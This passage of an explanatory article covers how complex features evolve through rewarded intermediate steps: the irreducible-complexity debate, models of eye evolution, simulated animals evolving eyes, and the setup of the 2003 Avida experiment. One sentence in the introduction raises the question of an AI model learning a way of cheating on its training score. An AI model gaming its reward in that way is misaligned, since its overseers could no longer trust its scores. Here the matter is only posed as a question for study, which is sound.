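# How complex features evolve through rewarded intermediate steps: digital organisms, eyes and trained AI systems

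## Complex features, small steps and the irreducible-complexity objection

In evolutionary biology, a complex feature is one that depends on many parts acting together, such as an eye, a wing or the spinning filament that many bacteria use to swim. Biologists explain such features as the result of a long series of small changes, many of which were useful when they appeared. This is hard to check in animals, whose early forms died out long ago. Researchers have therefore turned to microbes, which pass through thousands of generations in a laboratory, and to digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for processing time. Richard Lenski and colleagues ran the best-known digital experiment in 2003, using software called Avida. Their programs evolved a complex logic function only when simpler functions were also rewarded. Training an AI system also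 involves a long series of small changes guided by a score, which raises the similar question of whether a model learns a difficult ability, or a way of cheating on the score, only if easier versions are rewarded first.

Organisms pass copies of their genes to their offspring. A mutation is an error in the copying, such as a changed letter of DNA, a deleted stretch or a duplicated gene. Some mutations affect how well their carriers survive and reproduce. Helpful ones tend to become more common over the generations and harmful ones rarer, a process called natural selection. Fitness is an organism's expected rate of reproduction in its environment, so the same mutation can raise fitness in one environment and lower it in another.

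Small differences in fitness are enough. Take a bacterial variant that makes up one millionth of a population and multiplies 1% faster per generation than the rest. Its numbers relative to the others grow by a factor of 1.01 each generation. Over 1,400 generations that comes to a factor of about 1.1 million, and the variant then accounts for roughly half the population. (A brand-new mutation is less secure than this sum suggests, since its only carrier may die by accident before it divides.)

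Mutations do not arise because an organism needs them. Hermann Muller (1946) concluded from this in his Nobel lecture, *The Production of Mutations*, that if adaptation comes from selection, heritable variation must run in many directions to give selection a wide range to work on. Most of that variation is useless, but the process is productive because the useful variations accumulate.

### The arithmetic of partial progress

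Suppose a feature needs five parts, and in any one trial (such as a birth) a given missing part has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing. If each part is useful as soon as it appears, the lineage keeps it and can add the next one later. Each part takes 100 trials on average, so acquiring all five one after another takes about 5 × 100 = 500 trials.

Now suppose that no part is useful until all five are present, and that a part on its own disappears. All five must then appear in the same trial. The chance is (1/100)⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, so the average wait is 10 billion trials, 20 million times as long.

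When some parts are useful singly and others only together, the largest jump accounts for almost all the trials. If three parts are useful singly and the other two only as a pair, the total is 3 × 100 + 100² = 10,300 trials. If two are useful singly and the other three only as a trio, it is 2 × 100 + 100³ = 1,000,200. Larger jumps are possible but slow. A population with a million births per generation would make the 10 billion trials needed for a five-part jump in 10,000 generations, but a six-part jump would take a million generations.

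A rewarded intermediate step is a stage that raises fitness in its own right. The search takes 500 trials if every stage is such a step, and 10 billion if none before the last is. The dispute over complex features is largely about which of these cases real features resemble, and arithmetic cannot settle that question.

### Darwin's test

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin wrote that his theory "would absolutely break down" if anyone could demonstrate a complex organ that "could not possibly have been formed by numerous, successive, slight modifications". He added that he could find no such case, and he argued at length that the eye was not one.

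The size of the modifications matters because selection explains complexity only when it accumulates many slight changes. If a complex organ appeared all at once, selection could explain why it spread through the population, but its complexity would still be due to luck.

To meet Darwin's test, a critic has to show that no gradual path exists, not just that nobody knows one. Darwin expected such ignorance because improved descendants tend to drive the intermediate forms to extinction. He admitted that he could not imagine the steps that led to the electric organs of certain fishes. But the tissue of those organs closely resembles ordinary muscle, and he thought biologists knew far too little to conclude that no transition was possible.

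### Behe's argument

Michael Behe, a biochemist at Lehigh University, claimed in *Darwin's Black Box* (1996) that some molecular systems inside cells meet Darwin's test. Behe accepts that species share common ancestors, but he disputes that mutation and selection could have built these systems, which he attributes to an intelligent designer. Biologists have overwhelmingly rejected his argument, but it raises a real difficulty in a form that people can examine.

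His central term is irreducible complexity. As Behe (2001) restates the book's definition in *Reply to My Critics*, an irreducibly complex system is a single system of several well-matched, interacting parts that contribute to its basic function, where removing any one part "causes the system to effectively cease functioning". His example is a household mousetrap, which has a platform, a hammer that strikes the mouse, a spring that drives the hammer, a bar that holds the hammer back and a catch that releases the bar. If any one of the five is missing, the trap catches no mice at all.

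Behe's best-known biological example is the bacterial flagellum, a filament that a motor at the cell's surface turns like a propeller. He argues that anything that swims this way needs at least a paddle, a rotor and a motor, and he estimates that the full machinery requires around forty proteins.

The philosopher Paul Draper (2002), in *Irreducible Complexity and Darwinian Gradualism*, reconstructs the argument against gradual evolution with more care than most of Behe's opponents. It runs like this:

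1. If an irreducibly complex system evolved gradually, it did so by a direct route or an indirect one. On a direct route the system performs one function throughout, by one mechanism, and gets better at it. On an indirect route the function or the mechanism changes along the way.
2. Direct routes are impossible. A precursor that lacks a part does not work, so selection has nothing to preserve.
3. Indirect routes are possible but improbable, and the improbability rises steeply with the number of interacting parts.
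4. Gradual evolution of a system that is both irreducibly complex and very complex is therefore extremely unlikely.

Behe then infers design, a step that Draper leaves aside as too little developed to assess. Behe's argument against gradualism relies on two different properties of a system. Its need for every part is meant to rule out direct evolutionary routes, while its large number of parts is meant to make indirect routes hopelessly unlikely.

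A system has to have both properties in the right combination, and Behe's examples may not. Draper notes that Behe argues for the necessity of only three parts of the cilium, a beating hair-like structure, and calls it very likely that many of the others are necessary too. For the flagellum, the biochemist David Ussery pointed to bacteria whose flagella work with 33 proteins. Behe replied that a system may contain useful extras alongside its essential parts, as a car runs without its radio but not without its battery. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens his case. If only a few of the forty proteins are essential, an indirect route only has to produce a small working core, and a direct route can add the rest one improvement at a time.

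Some attempts to show that Behe's systems are reducible have failed. Russell Doolittle, an expert on blood clotting, cited mice that lacked two clotting genes and were, he wrote, normal for all practical purposes. Behe went back to the experiment and found that the mice could not form clots, that they bled, and that pregnancy killed the females. Losing one gene had only spared them the damage that losing the other causes on its own.

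### Parts that change function

Darwin gave the oldest reply to the claim that indirect routes are improbable. He argued that an organ may begin with one use and end with another. One of his examples was the swimbladder of fishes, which he believed had turned from a float into a lung, though biologists now think the lung became the float. A better example is his comparison of two groups of barnacles. In one, two small folds of skin hold the eggs in place with a sticky secretion and also help slightly with breathing. In the other, the corresponding folds are large gills and hold no eggs. Selection for breathing could enlarge folds that already existed because they held eggs.

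A precursor function is a simpler ability whose machinery a more complex one later reuses. The cell biologist Kenneth Miller argued against Behe using the three small bones of the mammalian middle ear. Hearing fails if one is missing, yet fossils show how two of them moved there from the reptilian jaw. The example refutes the view that an irreducibly complex system cannot evolve at all, but Behe does not hold that view. Draper observes that the ear evolved by an indirect route, which Behe allows, and that Miller's system has only five components, too few to test a claim about very complex systems.

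Behe also doubts indirect routes because the parts of a machine have to fit one another. A garage may contain a wooden stick, a clock spring, a crowbar, a darning needle and a bottle cap, but nobody could assemble them into a mousetrap without first reshaping most of them. By his argument, parts that evolved for separate jobs should also need reshaping before they could work together.

Draper has two answers. The first is that the close fit may have evolved late. Roughly matched parts could work together poorly at first, and selection could then improve their fit. To rule this out, Behe would have to show that the system fails completely unless its parts fit closely from the start. Draper suspects that some of Behe's systems are like that, but says he lacks the expertise to judge. His second answer applies whether or not they are. Most of the parts may have evolved together, already fitted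 to one another, in a system that did something else. One or two additions then give the system a new function, and parts that were only helpful for the old function are essential for the new one.

There is a hint of such a history in the flagellum. Several proteins at its base closely resemble those in a needle-like device that some disease-causing bacteria use to inject toxins into other cells. A subset of flagellum-like parts can therefore be useful for something other than swimming. The resemblance is good evidence that the two structures share ancestry, but it doesn't show which came first. If the needle descends from the flagellum, it cannot have been the flagellum's precursor.

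### Supports that disappear

A simpler flaw in the claim that direct routes are impossible is its assumption that evolution only adds parts. Evolution can also remove them, much as masons build a stone arch over a timber frame and then take the frame away. The finished arch falls if it loses a stone, so someone who saw only the finished arch might conclude that all its stones went up at once.

Draper gives a biological version of the argument. A part, Z, performs some function poorly. A second part, A, improves the performance, and later a third, B, improves it further. The system ZAB can lose any one of these parts and still function to some degree. If A and B together now work better without Z, or use less energy, selection favours the loss of Z. Both remaining parts are then essential, and the function has been performed at every stage. One objection is that Z alone must have worked by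 a different mechanism, which would make the route indirect. Draper replies that Z can itself be a pair of parts that works as AB does and loses its members one at a time.

TalkOrigins, an online archive of replies to creationist arguments, illustrates the same sequence with a stone bridge. Three blocks side by side form a crude bridge. Someone lays a long slab across the top, which changes little, and then removes the middle block. The two outer blocks now support the slab, which carries the traffic, and removing any of these three stones would make the bridge fail.

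This reply refutes the objection if "impossible" is taken strictly, because it shows that a system that satisfies the 1996 definition can arise by a direct route. It does not show that any particular molecular machine once had a part like Z, and a part that disappeared a billion years ago may have left no trace.

### Useful parts that become necessary

No part has to disappear for this to happen. Muller described the process in 1918, decades before Behe wrote, while explaining why so many mutations kill. In a passage that TalkOrigins reproduces, he describes a complicated machine that grows gradually, in which parts that were "originally merely an asset finally became necessary" because other parts had changed to depend on them. This is why he thought most mutations would be harmful. In 1939 he used the same idea to explain why evolution rarely runs backwards. An organism cannot safely lose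 a new feature once later changes depend on it. Muller therefore expected gradual evolution to produce interlocking parts.

The evolutionary biologist H. Allen Orr used this against Behe in a review of *Darwin's Black Box*. In Orr's account, part A first does a job, perhaps poorly, and part B is then added because it helps. Later, A changes in a way that relies on B, so the system needs both. Orr's example was the lung, which was useful but not essential to animals at the water's edge and became indispensable once their descendants had adapted to life on land.

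Behe rejected the example but conceded part of the logic. He answered that a lung is not a single system in his sense, and that an animal that loses a leg still breathes. But he granted that one protein might have a weak activity, that a second might stabilise it, and that further mutations might leave the first unable to work alone. His definition had not excluded such cases, so he added the word "necessarily". An irreducibly complex system is now one necessarily composed of several parts, because its mechanism cannot work with fewer. He argued that a lever needs a fulcrum, and rotary swimming needs a paddle, a rotor and a motor, so no part A could have produced even weak swimming alone.

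Muller's argument therefore works against the original definition but not the amended one. Under the amended definition, however, removing parts one at a time is no longer enough to identify an irreducibly complex system, since the two-protein system would also stop working if it lost a part. One has to show that no simpler arrangement could do the job by the same mechanism. For the flagellum, Behe shows that three functional components are necessary in this sense, not forty proteins. Muller's process can explain how later additions became essential, but only a change of function or mechanism can produce the core, so the argument again depends on how improbable such changes are.

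### Unselected steps, and what a real case requires

Behe also acknowledged a deeper problem, which is that his definition concerns removing parts from a finished machine, whereas evolution has to bring parts together. The philosopher Robert Pennock had exposed this problem with the example of a precise chronometer that loses a part and still works as a plainer watch. Behe hoped to correct the definition in later work, but Pennock (2003) reported in *Creationism and Intelligent Design*, a review of the movement behind Behe's argument, that the promised revision had not appeared.

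One of Behe's other formulations does address the problem, however. According to the American Scientific Affiliation, a society of Christians in the sciences, Behe's 2002 response to critics defines an irreducibly complex *pathway* as one that contains one or more unselected steps, which are mutations necessary for the outcome that selection did not favour when they occurred. The degree of irreducible complexity is the number of such steps.

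This definition is better because it refers to what matters in the five-part calculation. It also makes the difficulty a matter of degree rather than an impossibility. A pathway with one unselected step is hardly a barrier, and even several such steps need not happen together. A mutation that does nothing can linger, or spread by chance, until the second mutation occurs; as Draper remarks, it may occur in an organism that is thriving for other reasons. Waiting times like the 100² of the earlier sum apply only if the first change disappears whenever the second is absent. The actual wait depends on the population size, the mutation rate and whether the intermediate form is harmless or harmful. A stepping stone is any earlier change that a later feature depends on, whether it helped, did nothing or did harm when it appeared. Rewarded intermediate steps are the most favourable kind.

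The drawback of the better definition is that nobody can determine the number of unselected steps by examining the finished machine. Removing parts shows only how the parts depend on each other today. The University of Utah's *Irreducible Complexity* makes this its main objection. It accepts that some organs may have been impossible to evolve by small advantageous steps, but argues that failure after the removal of a part does not identify them. *Evolving Complex Stuff*, a Panda's Thumb blog post on the Avida work, adds that dismantling a system cannot reveal supports that have since disappeared or earlier components that later ones replaced.

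Anyone who claims that a system could not have evolved gradually needs to estimate how improbable the available routes are, which Behe did not do. The routes his critics proposed prove that gradual evolution is possible in principle, but not that any given system took one of them. To show that, a biologist would need the sequence of earlier forms, what each one did, evidence that ordinary mutations lead from one to the next, and an explanation of why each form lasted long enough to give rise to its successor. In the 1990s this was largely missing for Behe's examples, and several of his harshest reviewers said so. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne wrote that it might never be possible to envisage the earliest pathways.

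An early attempt to answer the objection by experiment fell short. Barry Hall, at the University of Rochester, deleted the gene for the enzyme that the gut bacterium *E. coli* uses to split the sugar lactose, and the bacteria evolved a replacement. Miller presented this as an irreducibly complex system evolving in the laboratory. Behe objected that only one component had been missing, that the replacement enzyme could already split lactose slightly, and that Hall had to add a chemical to switch on the protein that lets lactose into the cell. These objections are sound, and the experiment does not show a system of several parts coming together. Behe also counted it as evidence for design, but that does not follow, because gradualists would also predict a small improvement in an enzyme that already worked slightly.

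Behe himself proposed a harder test, which is to put bacteria without a flagellum under selection for movement for ten thousand generations and see whether a flagellum or anything equally complex appears. Success would refute him, as he says, but failure would mean much less, because ten thousand generations in a few flasks is a tiny sample of what bacteria have been through in nature. Experimenters who work with digital organisms can look for the missing evidence directly, because they can save every ancestor and rerun the whole history under different rewards.

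### Gradient descent and reinforcement learning

Training builds up abilities in AI systems by a different process. A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, of which a large model has many billions. Gradient descent is the standard way to set them. The loss L measures how bad the network's output is. The method calculates the gradient ∇L, the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, and then moves all the parameters a small distance downhill: θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old), where θ stands for the parameters and η sets the size of the step. Reinforcement learning trains a system on its own attempts, rewarding each according to how well it did and making rewarded behaviour more probable, in neural networks usually through gradient steps. Both methods resemble natural selection in that they keep changes that score better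 and build on them. But mutation varies organisms blindly and selection sorts the results afterwards, whereas gradient descent works out in advance which way to adjust every parameter at once. That makes it far faster wherever the score has a slope. When the reward is sparse, meaning that it comes only with complete success, and the system never succeeds, all its attempts score the same and there is no slope to follow.

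## The eye: a sequence in which every small change improves vision

In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin admitted that the formation of the eye by natural selection seemed "absurd in the highest possible degree". Opponents often stop the quotation there, but he went on to argue that if many gradations lead from a simple eye to a perfect one, and each is useful to its owner, the difficulty lies only in imagining the process. Even sympathetic writers misrepresent the passage. *Paleoinspired Vision* (2024), which models the evolution of colour vision with machine learning, opens with the first half alone and attributes to Darwin the view that natural selection of the eye "can hardly be considered real". In the first edition of the *Origin*, those words refer to the difficulty of believing that natural selection could form the eye.

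Living animals show many of the gradations. Some invertebrates have only a spot of pigment that detects light, and others have a cup without a lens. Zimmer (2026), in a *New York Times* report on eye evolution, quotes an 1860 letter in which Darwin told the botanist Asa Gray that the eye still gave him "a cold shudder", though he thought these known gradations ought to cure it. But living species are not one another's ancestors, and comparing them does not show how long the changes would take. Creationists in the 1990s put the time at many billions of years. This annoyed Dan-Eric Nilsson, a neurobiologist at Lund University in Sweden, who calculated the time with his colleague Susanne Pelger. Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, estimated a few hundred thousand years.

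### Why each change pays

The calculation starts from a flat, circular patch of light-sensitive cells, with dark pigment behind and around it and a transparent protective layer on top. Nilsson and Pelger assume that selection always favours finer spatial resolution, the ability to tell apart light from neighbouring directions. The flat patch has almost no spatial resolution because each cell receives light from the whole hemisphere in front of it. The animal can tell how bright the light is, but not whether it comes from the left or the right.

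If the patch sinks into a pit, the walls shade every cell from some directions. A cell at the centre of the floor receives light through an angle of 2 × arctan(A/2P), where A is the width of the opening and P is the depth. That angle is 180° for a flat patch, 90° when the depth is half the width and 53° when the two are equal. Light from the left and light from the right fall mostly on different cells.

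Resolution improves whenever the ratio of the opening's width to the pit's depth (A/P) falls, so deepening the pit and narrowing the opening both help. In a pit 100 micrometres wide and 20 deep, the ratio is 5. Deepening the pit by 10 micrometres lowers the ratio to 3.3, while narrowing the opening by 10 lowers it only to 4.5. In a pit 100 wide and 200 deep, the ratio starts at 0.5, and the same two changes lower it to 0.48 and 0.45, so narrowing now helps more. For very small changes, the two are equally effective when depth equals width. Nilsson and Pelger therefore expect selection to deepen the pit first and then gradually shift to narrowing the opening. The result is a chamber with a small hole, which works like a pinhole camera. The chambered nautilus, a relative of the squid, has such an eye.

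Narrowing the hole eventually stops improving vision because it also shuts out light. Halving the diameter cuts the light to a quarter. Photons arrive at random, and a count that averages N typically varies by about √N, so the uncertainty is 10% for a cell that catches 100 photons and 20% for one that catches 25. This noise hides faint contrasts. The best opening therefore depends on the eye's size and the brightness, and a smaller one loses more detail to noise than it gains in sharpness.

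A lens avoids this limit by sharpening the image without dimming it. If the protein in the clear substance that fills the chamber becomes slightly denser in the middle, that region has a higher refractive index, meaning that it bends light more. Rays from any one direction then land on a slightly smaller area of the retina. Even a lens far too weak to focus light therefore improves vision, and each increase in strength improves it further until the focus falls on the retina. In the model, the refractive index at the centre of the lens rises from 1.35 to 1.52, close to the upper limit for biological material. At the same time, the lens changes from an ellipsoid into a sphere and moves to the retina's centre of curvature, and the rim of the opening stretches into an iris. The finished eye has the geometry typical of aquatic animals, with a focal length 2.55 times the radius of the lens.

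### From steps to generations

Nilsson and Pelger measured the whole transformation in steps of 1%. A length that grows by 1% at every step doubles after about 70 steps. They calculated how much each dimension of the eye changes across eight stages and converted refractive index into protein concentration. They then added up the steps as if only one thing changed at a time, which gave a total of 1,829.

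To turn steps into time they used a standard equation for how a trait responds to selection in one generation:

R = h² × i × V × m

Here m is the average value of the trait, such as the depth of the pit, and V is the spread of the trait in the population as a fraction of m. The selection intensity i measures how far the animals that reproduce differ from the population average, in units of that spread. The heritability h² is the share of that difference their offspring inherit. Nilsson and Pelger used a common value for heritability, 0.5, and deliberately low values for V and i, 0.01 each. The response is then 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005 of the average, or 0.005% per generation. A pit 100 micrometres deep would deepen by 0.005 micrometres per generation.

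At that rate, a 1% step takes about 199 generations. The whole sequence of 1,829 steps takes n generations, where 1.00005ⁿ = 1.01¹⁸²⁹, so n = 363,992.

| Stages | Main change | Steps of 1% | Generations (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Flat patch becomes a shallow pit | 176 | 35,000 |
| 2 to 3 | Pit deepens to a hemisphere | 362 | 72,000 |
| 3 to 4 | Retina grows on and the opening starts to close | 270 | 54,000 |
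| 4 to 5 | Opening narrows further | 225 | 45,000 |
| 5 to 6 | A weak lens appears | 192 | 38,000 |
| 6 to 7 | Lens strengthens and becomes rounder | 308 | 61,000 |
| 7 to 8 | Lens comes into focus and the iris forms | 296 | 59,000 |
| All | | 1,829 | 364,000 |

Small aquatic animals often have about one generation a year, so this comes to roughly 364,000 years. Animals with eyes go back about 550 million years. In *The biggest problem in selling evolution* (2009), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, Jerry Coyne pointed out that this is enough time for eyes to have evolved more than 1,500 times in succession. Even if the response to selection were a thousand times weaker than assumed, there would still have been time. The estimate is also longer because it assumes that changes happen one after another, whereas a real population can deepen a pit and thicken a lens in the same generation.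 Nilsson told Zimmer that the figure is "not precise in any way at all" but shows that there was plenty of time.

### Berlinski's criticism

Nilsson and Pelger chose the order of the changes themselves, from optical theory, and calculated how long selection would take to carry a population along that route. They had no program that simulated the eye evolving, though many admirers of the paper described one. Richard Dawkins, for example, wrote in *River Out of Eden* (1995) that they had set up computer models in which the eye changed at random, kept only small improvements and deformed on the screen into a cup and then a camera.

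David Berlinski, an author of popular books on mathematics and a critic of Darwinism, centred his attack on this. In *A Scientific Scandal*, Berlinski (2003) quotes a 2001 email in which Nilsson agreed that the article did not rest on a simulation, adding that he knew of nobody who had made one successfully and that his group was working on it. The physicist Matt Young, whom Berlinski had also criticised, replied that a calculation of acuity in 1% increments, with photon noise included, could fairly count as a computer-aided simulation. That stretches the word too far, because a simulation of evolution has to generate variants and select among them, as Avida does. *The Evolution of Complex Organs*, a review for teachers of evolution, calls the work a theoretical model and warns that real eyes need not have followed its straight path.

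Berlinski also argued that the time would grow enormously if the changes had to arise by chance. In his example, the word "at" becomes "do" in two steps if somebody picks the letters, but takes 26 × 26 = 676 changes on average if the letters are drawn at random from an urn. That figure assumes that the halfway stage has no value, whereas Nilsson and Pelger argue that intermediate stages are useful. If the first correct letter stays in place, the average falls to 52. Nilsson and Pelger's model also includes variation through the factor V, which stands for ordinary differences within a generation, such as some animals having slightly deeper pits than others. They assume, without showing it, that mutation keeps renewing those differences for hundreds of thousands of generations.

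Berlinski's complaint that the paper omits its workings is stronger. It gives the total of 1,829 steps without the measurements behind it, so a reader cannot check the sum. Berlinski takes the paper to mean that the patch becomes 80,129,540 times "larger (or greater or grander)", a figure that comes from multiplying 1.01 by itself 1,829 times. The number is the product of many modest changes in different parts of the eye, none of which grows by anything like that factor. Nilsson and Pelger offered it only as a measure of the total change, comparable to stretching a 10-centimetre finger to 8,000 kilometres. If each step yielded only half the acuity they assume, as Berlinski suggests it might, twice as many steps would be needed and the time would rise to about 728,000 generations, which hardly matters against 550 million years.

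A larger gap, as Berlinski rightly points out, is that Nilsson and Pelger do not weigh sharper vision against the tissue, energy and rearrangement it requires. It is an advantage only if the benefit outweighs these. (His example, the rebuilding of a skull to make room for an eye socket, does not apply to the soft-bodied animals in which eyes began.) Nilsson and Pelger show that every small change improves vision, but not that every change also raised fitness. That further assumption is plausible for an animal that already uses light to guide its movements, but not for every animal.

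Chang, Abalusi and colleagues, in *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application*, built a tool that lets users change the values behind the 1994 estimate and compare the result with the fossil record. Their preliminary analyses supported the estimate, though they noted that it covers only the geometry of an isolated eye. Williams (2011), in *Simulation for the Evolution of the Australian Netting Spider PM Eye*, added the random variation that Berlinski had said was missing. His program randomly varied 13 measurements of a spider's eye and produced hundreds of eyes with optics as good as the real animal's. The first such eyes appeared after 8 million to 35 million program cycles. These cycles don't correspond to spider generations, so they can't be used to estimate how long the eye took to evolve, but the results show that random variation combined with selection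 can produce a good eye.

### Cells, proteins and brains

The 1994 model starts with cells that already detect light and includes no nerves or brain. It describes the lens only by its shape and density, but a real lens also needs proteins that stay clear and dissolved at very high concentrations. Many of these proteins are known to have evolved from proteins with other functions. Alpha-crystallin, one of the main proteins in the human lens, belongs to a family that stops other proteins from clumping together when a cell is under stress. Ducks and crocodiles build part of their lenses from lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that other tissues use to process sugar, and in the duck a single gene supplies both the lens and the rest of the body. Squid lens proteins descend from an enzyme that neutralises poisons. Since refractive power depends mainly on how much protein is present, a cell could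 begin a lens by making more of a protein it already had, which fits the gradual increase in refractive power in the model.

Simple eyes still exist, even though a focused eye can evolve in a few hundred thousand years. Nilsson and Pelger argue that this is because an eye is of little use by itself. A slow-moving worm with the eyes of a fish would also need large visual centres in its brain to interpret the image, further circuits to act on it, and muscles and fins quick enough to make the action worthwhile. Without these, the worm may benefit from nothing more complex than a cup that detects passing shadows, so selection would not favour a better eye.

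In papers from 2009 on, Nilsson developed this answer by sorting vision according to what an animal uses it for. The least demanding tasks, such as setting a body clock or sensing depth in water, need only a measure of brightness. Steering towards or away from light needs cells with pigment on one side, so that they respond to the light's direction. Finding a way around obstacles, or keeping a steady course, needs a coarse image. Recognising prey, predators and mates needs a sharp image, and usually a lens. In this account, an eye improves when a new behaviour makes better information useful, and an animal that never takes up the behaviour keeps the simpler eye. The 1994 model instead assumes that selection favours acuity for its own sake.

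### Simulated animals that evolve eyes for a task

In *What if eye...?* (2025), Tiwary, Young and colleagues, including Nilsson, ran a more ambitious version of the simulation Dawkins had imagined. They evolved the eyes of simulated animals, each a small sphere that can steer and change speed in a virtual world. Each of the 16 animals in a population receives an eye design and an untrained neural network. The network learns by reinforcement, for up to a million time steps, to use the input from the animal's eyes. The program then scores the animal's behaviour, not the quality of the image, and an evolutionary algorithm varies the better designs to make the next generation.

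All the populations started with a single eye that had one light-sensitive cell, but the eyes they evolved depended on their task. Some animals had to cross a maze quickly without touching the walls. After 50 generations, most of these had about seven small eyes spread around the body, with four cells each. Others had to find a ball representing food among balls representing poison, which differed only in the rotation of a fine pattern. These evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 cells each, which gave them sharper vision but a narrower view than the maze runners had.

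In a separate experiment, Tiwary and colleagues retraced the second half of Nilsson and Pelger's sequence. They started with the eyes of the food seekers and at first let only the pupil's size change. The pupil shrank, through a cup-like stage to something near a pinhole, and performance levelled off because the image had become too dark. After 30 generations they allowed the eye to evolve a transparent element that could bend light. By about generation 50 this element was slightly convex. Later it became a proper lens and the pupil opened again, so the eye gathered more light without losing sharpness. By generation 130 the best animals were reliably finding food, whereas those without lenses had mostly found it by accident.

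Performance fell when the transparent element first appeared, whereas in Nilsson and Pelger's 1994 account the first trace of a lens already improves vision. It fell because the program introduced elements of random shape, most of which scattered the light. A real lens more likely began as a slight thickening of clear material already in the eye, as Nilsson and Pelger assume. But the experiment shows that whether a first step helps can depend on the available variants as well as on the laws of optics.

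The results are also relevant to the worm with the eyes of a fish. When Tiwary and colleagues varied acuity and network size together, a larger network improved performance only if the eyes also became sharper, and further increases in sharpness helped less and less if the network stayed the same size. In MIT Media Lab's *Why have so many different eyes evolved?*, Lauren Sumner-Rooney, an evolutionary biologist outside the project, says that earlier models treated vision in isolation and that this one comes much closer to how biology works.

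The simulation is still very different from natural evolution. Its evolutionary algorithm adjusts its own pattern of mutation to speed up the search, which nature does not do. The inherited instructions specify the number of eyes, the pupil and the lens directly, so there are no genes or embryos. The scoring is also generous, because an animal earns credit for any progress towards its goal, as well as a bonus for reaching the food and a penalty for reaching the poison. An animal with poor vision can therefore still score slightly higher than one with none.

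### A detour in the history of vertebrate eyes

The history of the human eye may have been much less direct than the path described in 1994. In February 2026, George Kafetzis, Michael Bok, Thomas Baden and Nilsson proposed in *Current Biology* that vertebrate eyes descend from a single eye in the middle of the head. According to the summary in *The Strange Origin of The Human Eye* (Öz, 2026), an ancestor that may have had light-sensitive organs on both sides of its head began living in a burrow and filtering food from the water about 600 million years ago. It no longer needed to steer, and the paired organs gradually disappeared. A patch of light-sensitive cells in the middle of the head remained, since the animal could still use it to tell day from night and up from down.

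When its descendants began to swim again, better vision became valuable, and selection had only the middle patch to work on. According to Zimmer, cups formed on either side of the patch and helped the animals to stay upright. The cups later moved to the sides of the head, acquired new connections and became the retinas. Part of the original organ survives as the pineal gland, which helps to regulate sleep. If this is right, the ancestors of vertebrates lost their eyes when eyes were no longer useful to their way of life, and later evolved new ones from an organ with a different function. A model in which selection favours sharper vision throughout cannot account for this loss and rebuilding, though it may describe the later change from cup to lens quite well.

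The single-eyed ancestor is a reconstruction from living species, and nobody has found a fossil of it. Press statements from Lund University, *One-eyed creature gave rise to our modern eyes*, and the University of Sussex, *Sussex research shows humans descended from one-eyed ‘Cyclops’*, nevertheless present it as a finding. The main evidence is the mixture of cells in the vertebrate retina. Rods and cones belong to one ancient family of light-sensitive cells, while several of the cells that process their signals are related to another. In many other animals the two families serve separate light-sensing systems, but the middle organ may already have contained both.

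Earlier papers proposed similar ideas. In 2019 *Cis-regulatory basis of sister cell type divergence in the vertebrate retina* suggested that the side eyes evolved by reusing the genes that build a middle eye. Some reptiles, amphibians and young lampreys still have a middle eye, and its light-sensitive cells connect directly to the cells that carry signals to the brain, without the intermediate layer found in most vertebrate retinas. The hagfish, a primitive vertebrate, reportedly has the same direct connection in its paired eyes. In 2020 *An enigmatic translocation of the vertebrate primordial eye field* reported that expert opinion was moving towards the view that a single eye was duplicated.

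Karthik Shekhar, a computational biologist at Berkeley who took no part in the 2026 work, told Zimmer that the idea was compelling but that "the jury is still out". He suggested testing it by comparing the cells of the pineal gland and the retina across many vertebrates and looking for deep molecular similarities. Baden's group has begun to do this in zebrafish. Fossils of some of the earliest known vertebrates, from 518 million years ago, may complicate the idea. They have traces of eyes with lenses and retinas on the sides of the head and a second pair, also with lenses and retinas, on top, which the proposal did not predict.

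## The 2003 Avida experiment: a lineage of programs followed step by step

Unlike the eye, the complex feature that evolved in the 2003 Avida experiment has a complete recorded history. The feature is a logic function called EQU, which compares two strings of binary digits and outputs 1 at each position where they agree. The microbiologist Richard Lenski ran the experiment with the computer scientist Charles Ofria, the physicist Christoph Adami and Robert Pennock, the philosopher who had criticised Behe's definition. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports that EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The team traced each of the 23 back to the ancestor.

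### How Avida works

Avida followed several earlier attempts to make computer programs evolve. In *Avida*, Ofria and Wilke start with a system that Steen Rasmussen wrote in 1990, whose copy command sometimes wrote a random instruction in place of the right one. The programs soon began copying code into one another, until none could reproduce. A year later Thomas Ray prevented this with a system called Tierra, which required programs to reserve memory before writing to it. Ray's programs evolved, partly by becoming shorter, since a short program takes less time to copy. Adami then gave extra processing time to Tierra programs that carried out particular calculations. In 1993 he, Ofria and C. Titus Brown began building Avida for experiments of this kind.

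A digital organism in Avida has a genome, which is a list of instructions, and a simulated processor that carries them out in order. The list is circular, so the processor goes back to the start when it reaches the end. The processor has three registers, AX, BX and CX, each holding one 32-digit binary number, and two stacks for storing more numbers. Each instruction is one of 26 types. Some move numbers between registers and stacks, some do arithmetic or make comparisons, and some control jumps or copy the genome. An instruction called IO outputs the number in a register and replaces it with a new input. Only one instruction, nand, is a logic operation.

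In Avida every sequence of instructions is a legal program, so a mutated genome can always be run, even if it does nothing useful. A random change to ordinary software, by contrast, often produces something a computer cannot run. Avida avoids this problem because its instructions take no arguments. Three of them, nop-A, nop-B and nop-C, do nothing by themselves but can change which register the preceding instruction uses. For example, IO normally uses BX, but IO followed by nop-C uses CX.

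To reproduce, an organism reserves memory, copies its genome into it one instruction at a time and splits off the copy. In the 2003 experiment, each copied instruction had a 0.0025 chance of mutating into a different one. Each copied genome also had a 0.05 chance of gaining an instruction and a 0.05 chance of losing one. The ancestor was 50 instructions long, so it averaged 50 × 0.0025 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.225 mutations per copy. Occasionally a genome also divided unevenly, which duplicated or deleted a longer stretch.

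Every population started as 3,600 identical ancestors that filled a grid. Each newborn organism killed and replaced either its parent or one of the eight organisms around it, chosen at random. Each run lasted 100,000 updates, and in each update the organisms carried out an average of 30 instructions each. The ancestor needed 189 instructions to produce one offspring, so a run lasted about 15,900 of the ancestor's generations (100,000 × 30 / 189).

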